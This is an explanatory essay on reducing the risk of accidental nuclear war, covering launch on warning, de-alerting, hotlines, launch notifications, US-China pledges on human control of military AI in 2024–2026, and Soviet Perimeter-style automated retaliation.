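In Barrett and colleagues' model of accidental war, giving officers an hour instead of 20 minutes would cut the share of alarms they leave unresolved from 0.3% to about 1 in 28 million. Even with the slowest average checking time the researchers considered, only 1 in 22,000 would remain unresolved after an hour. The model assumes that officers resolve alarms at a steady rate, which may not be true for a fault nobody understands. But after an hour, the absence of explosions would show that the alarm was false anyway.

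Defenders of launch on warning argue that an enemy might be more tempted to strike if it expected the United States to wait. An attack could also kill the president or cut the communications needed to order a response. These objections are serious, but they are weaker for a country with many submarines at sea and commanders who can take over from the president than for one that relies mainly on land-based missiles.

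AI could make more countries want the option to launch on warning. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) warns that a state may adopt this policy if it fears that a rival's AI threatens its ability to retaliate.

New missiles may shorten the time further. AI Frontiers puts it at less than ten minutes for hypersonic gliders, which manoeuvre around sensors and get closer before detection. That is probably too pessimistic for intercontinental gliders, because satellites can detect the heat of the rockets that launch them. But a glider flies lower than a normal warhead, so distant radars detect it later. A president who waited for both satellites and radar to confirm the attack would have less time to decide.

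### What would taking missiles off alert change?

A missile on alert can launch within minutes of an order. Governments can take missiles off alert, or de-alert them, by adding a physical step that takes longer to reverse. Crews could lock a switch in each silo so that someone has to go there to reset it, or store the warheads separately, which could add days. A leader who believed a false alarm could not then launch those missiles before the error was discovered.

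Governments have taken weapons off alert before. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush took American bombers off alert, along with 450 older missiles that were due for retirement, and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev responded with similar steps. American bomber crews no longer wait beside armed aircraft every day, so a repeat of the June 1980 false alarm would be much less likely to lead them to start their engines.

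In 1994, Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin agreed to stop aiming missiles at each other's countries. The agreement had limited effect because crews could restore the old targets within minutes and neither side could check the other's computers.

Critics of de-alerting fear that countries would race to put their forces back on alert in a crisis. Suppose country A needs 12 hours to put its warheads back on its missiles and country B needs 24. If both start together, A will have a fully armed force for 12 hours while B is still working. B therefore has a reason to start early, perhaps in a crisis that would otherwise have passed. A would see trucks and crews at B's silos and could mistake this for preparation to attack and respond with force, which de-alerting was meant to prevent.

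Supporters reply that finishing first gains a country little if the other side has armed submarines at sea. A country could de-alert its silo-based missiles, which are the main reason for haste, and leave some submarines ready. This answers much of the objection for the United States, but less of it for a country that has few submarines or doubts they can stay hidden.

The race to restore alert would also take hours or days, which gives leaders time to talk, whereas a false alarm can force a decision in minutes. However, officers are most likely to believe an alarm during a severe crisis. If both sides had already put their missiles back on alert by then, de-alerting would have protected them mainly in peacetime, when the danger was lowest. The case for de-alerting is therefore strongest if restoring alert is slow and gives neither side an advantage.

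Each side would also want proof that the other had complied. Under the New START treaty, American and Russian inspectors could visit bases and count the warheads on selected missiles. Those visits stopped in 2020 and never resumed, and the treaty expired in February 2026, as National Herald's *Trump-Xi-Putin summit ends with little beyond photo ops and broad pledges* notes. In November the American, Chinese and Russian presidents promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but they gave no timetable and announced no arms control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

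### Telling the other side what happened

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, messages between Washington and Moscow could take many hours to arrive. The two governments opened a hotline the next year, using teleprinters instead of telephones so that leaders would have a written text and time to translate it.

An early use of the hotline came in June 1967, when Israeli forces attacked the American ship USS Liberty by mistake during Israel's war with its Arab neighbours. President Johnson sent aircraft to investigate and used the hotline to tell Moscow why they were flying. Soviet commanders might otherwise have thought the United States was joining the war.

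In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union each promised to tell the other immediately about any accident or unexplained incident that might set off a nuclear weapon. They also agreed to report unidentified objects on their warning systems, and signs of interference with those systems, if these could create a risk of nuclear war. In 1976 they added a procedure with standard messages, so that officials would not have to draft a text in an emergency.

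This agreement suits false alarms better than most later agreements do, but it has gaps. In 1979 and 1980 the false warnings came from NORAD's own computers, so there was arguably no unidentified object to report. A government may also be reluctant to tell a rival that its own warning system is faulty. It was Moscow that raised the matter, four days after the alarm of November 1979.

Governments can notify each other of missile launches to help prevent false alarms. Washington and Moscow agreed in 1988 to give each other at least 24 hours' notice of long-range missile launches, including the launch area and the planned impact area. When Russia suspended New START in 2023, it said it would keep sending these notices. A notice can fail if nobody passes it on, as happened with the Norwegian rocket in 1995. Governments also can't give advance notice of an accidental launch, such as that of India's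 BrahMos missile in 2022.

Presidents Clinton and Putin agreed in 2000 to build a joint warning centre in Moscow, where American and Russian officers would have shared data on launches that their sensors detected. The two countries had already run a temporary version in Colorado over the New Year, in case the change of date to 2000 confused warning computers.

The Moscow centre never opened. Negotiators could not agree on taxes and legal liability, and relations then worsened. In an incident like the one in 1995, a Russian officer at the centre could have asked an American colleague within minutes whether the United States also saw a single rocket heading north. The officers would still have depended on what each government chose to share, so Russia could not have treated a lack of American data as proof that no attack was under way.

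Hotlines between Washington and Beijing have often failed because nobody answered. In 2001, after a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance aircraft, the American ambassador spent hours trying to reach senior Chinese officials. In 2023 China's defence minister declined a call after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. In both cases the equipment worked, but Chinese leaders were not ready to talk or did not want to.

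Even a call that gets through may not convince the other side, because a government planning an attack would also claim that its bombers were reacting to a false alarm. Suppose an honest government would make the call 95% of the time and an attacker 80% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the call reduces the odds of an attack by only about a sixth. If the caller also sends its bomber crews back to their quarters, and an attacker would do both only 10% of the time, the odds fall more than ninefold. Hotlines are therefore most useful when the caller can back up the message with an action the other side can see.

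### Promises to keep humans in control

Governments have recently made several commitments about AI in nuclear command. Talks between the United States and China began badly in Switzerland in 2024. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), Chinese officials dismissed American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned the discussion to export controls. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told the newspaper that the Chinese naturally saw proposals to limit a technology as "a trap".

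Biden and Xi affirmed in November 2024 that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement rules out a computer that decides to launch, but not AI that filters satellite data or drafts the intelligence summary a president reads. It is much narrower than an agreement to keep AI out of nuclear command and control, which is how the Los Angeles Times describes it.

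American law has a similar limit. Section 1638 of the defence act for fiscal 2025 makes it US policy that AI should not weaken nuclear safeguards, including the principle that a person must act to carry out a president's order to use nuclear weapons. The policy guards against a machine launching weapons by itself, but it contains no test for whether the warning behind the order is sound, and Congress can change it.

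In 2022, the United States, Britain and France jointly pledged to maintain human control and involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. The word "informing" extends the pledge to warnings and intelligence, but a person could be involved and still have no way to spot a model's error.

A 2025 UN General Assembly resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command calls for human control over such systems. It is not legally binding, and the United States and Russia voted against it. It is therefore better evidence of what countries without nuclear weapons want than of what nuclear commanders will do.

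Su and colleagues find broad agreement on the need for human control but little on what it means. Two governments could therefore sign the same text and exempt different systems from it. Some may mean a human in the loop, while others may accept a human on the loop, who supervises the system and can step in to stop it. According to Su and colleagues, "nuclear command, control and communications" refers in China mainly to the software of technical command systems, while the American definition also covers the infrastructure for situational awareness and planning.

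### What did the November talks produce?

In September 2026 Washington and Beijing announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which match closely apart from one term. The next exchange was due by November.

The channel was still not in place that month. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries were "establishing" it, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent announced that they had agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

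Bessent's version, if both governments accept it, goes further than the 2024 statement because it also covers conventional operations. But Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) gives a more general account, in which Xi calls for AI always to remain under human control. Outlook India's *Trump Xi Taiwan* found no binding AI agreement in the Chinese account. According to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026), neither government had explained by 28 November how the understanding would work. The word "major" also allows a small automated action, such as a single air-defence battery firing at the wrong aircraft.

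udn's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that the dialogue itself, a separate meeting, was set for 27 November. It is unclear whether the dialogue took place or produced anything. The presidents' meeting therefore produced a stated principle but no known procedure for an emergency.

Officials have yet to settle most of the details that would make the channel useful. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asks what would count as an incident and who would staff the channel on each side. Chinese commentators quoted in 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* want rules on how quickly each side must report, what it must share and what happens if it doesn't. Paul Triolo, a specialist on Chinese technology policy, told VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first need a way to make its own companies report serious incidents.

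These proposals mainly concern AI agents that break into computers. For a false warning of attack, the label "AI incident" could cause delay, because officers may not know whether AI was responsible. In June 1980, NORAD took days to trace its false attack data to a circuit. A rule based on consequences, such as a duty to report any error that has caused forces to move, would be easier to apply. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution told VOA that an incident affecting nuclear command should quickly reach both leaders.

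### Would a leader hand over the decision?

AI Frontiers argues that promises to keep AI out of the nuclear launch decision address the wrong danger. Political leaders would not give up the most important decision of their lives, and authoritarian leaders are even less likely to share power. In China, only the chairman of the Central Military Commission can order a nuclear launch. A study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military found none for nuclear decisions. On this view, Biden and Xi agreed to such a promise easily because neither had considered doing otherwise.

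The argument is persuasive about peacetime politics, but some of its evidence is weak. A military is unlikely to advertise its most secret nuclear project in a published request. AI Frontiers also argues that leaders wouldn't follow a machine's advice against their own judgement. But a president woken by an alarm may not have formed a judgement yet, and could form one from a briefing that software has already shaped.

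Some people consider human control insufficient because authority over the launch is little help to a leader who can't tell that a warning is false. Shanahan, for example, worries about machine-written summaries. Su and colleagues similarly want governments to say which functions besides the final decision need human oversight.

AI Frontiers also expects AI to mislead people through deepfakes, faulty analysis and overconfidence, and to leave them less time to decide. The two positions differ mainly on whether pledges on launch authority are worth the effort. Sullivan valued the 2024 agreement as "a breaking of the seal" that showed the two countries could agree on something about AI. That is a reasonable defence of a first step, but two years later the talks had still not produced a working channel.

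### Perimeter and the incentive to automate

Leaders might also automate because they fear dying before they can retaliate. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, often known as Dead Hand. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) describes how it would monitor for a nuclear attack on Soviet territory and, if it could not reach the leadership, automatically pass launch authority to a lower-level officer operating the system.

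According to Soviet veterans' later accounts, leaders had to switch on the Soviet retaliation system Perimeter in a crisis. Its sensors detected the effects of nuclear explosions, such as flashes and tremors, so a satellite that mistook sunlight for missiles would not have been enough to trigger it. Perimeter may have reduced the pressure to launch on warning, since a leader who was unsure about an alarm could turn the system on and wait, knowing that retaliation would follow if he was killed.

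Perimeter shows that a government will automate part of the launch chain if it fears losing its leaders, which counts against the claim that governments would never delegate. But Soviet designers reportedly considered a fully automatic version and kept a human officer instead. Some American writers, including Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, want the United States to build its own dead hand.

Schwartz and Horowitz worry more about leaders using automation to make threats. A nuclear threat against another nuclear state is hard to believe, because carrying it out would invite retaliation and break a strong norm against using nuclear weapons. If a computer would carry out the threat automatically, the leader could not back down, so the threat would be easier to believe.

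In a survey experiment, British members of parliament and the public were given a scenario in which Russia had invaded Estonia and threatened a nuclear attack on NATO countries that came to Estonia's aid. Respondents found the threat more credible when automation would carry it out, and were more willing to back down. This gives states a reason to consider automation, but respondents were judging a hypothetical threat and risked nothing by their answers. A government would also have to convince its enemy that the automatic system existed and that nobody could turn it off.

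Removing anyone who could refuse to carry out such a threat makes it more believable, but also makes a false alarm more dangerous. The system would need sensors or software to detect a NATO intervention, and these could mistake an exercise or a false report for an attack. Officers who could refuse might catch the error. A government could claim to have removed them and secretly keep an off switch. That would be safer, but an enemy that suspected the switch existed would have less reason to back down.

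### What a rival can check, and what works in minutes

| Measure | Can a rival verify it? | Would it help within minutes? |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding not to launch on warning | No | Yes, against the country's own false alarms |
| Storing warheads separately | Largely, with inspections | Yes, because those missiles could not launch |
| Launch notification | Yes, by watching the flight | Yes, if radar crews receive it beforehand |
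| Joint warning centre | Partly, by comparing data | Probably, but it never opened |
| 1971 agreement and standard messages | Rarely | Possibly, if officials send the message at once |
| Hotline | The call, but not its truth | Only if someone with authority answers |
| Pledge of human control over launch | No | Only against a launch without human approval |
| US-China AI-incident channel | Not yet defined | Not until it has rules and staff |

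Inspectors can verify that a missile carries no warhead more easily than they can verify that a command system lacks a particular algorithm. They can look inside the missile, but no government would let a rival read its nuclear command software, and engineers could change the software after the inspection. Governments could instead exchange written procedures or invite each other to exercises in which officers reject a machine's warning. This would give some reassurance without revealing the code, because it would show what officers are trained to do, although it could not prove what would happen in a war.

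Verification matters less for a decision not to launch on warning. A country that makes this decision reduces the danger from its own false alarms even if its rivals don't believe it. But those rivals will still keep their missiles on alert, and a false alarm on their side could be just as deadly.

Governments could make the existing channels faster without a new treaty. They could give duty officers standing permission to send a short message, agreed in advance, whenever a false alarm has moved forces. In it, the officers could identify the forces involved, state that no attack order exists and say when the forces will stand down, so that the other side could check whether they do. In June 1980 such a message could have reached Moscow while the bomber crews were still in their aircraft.
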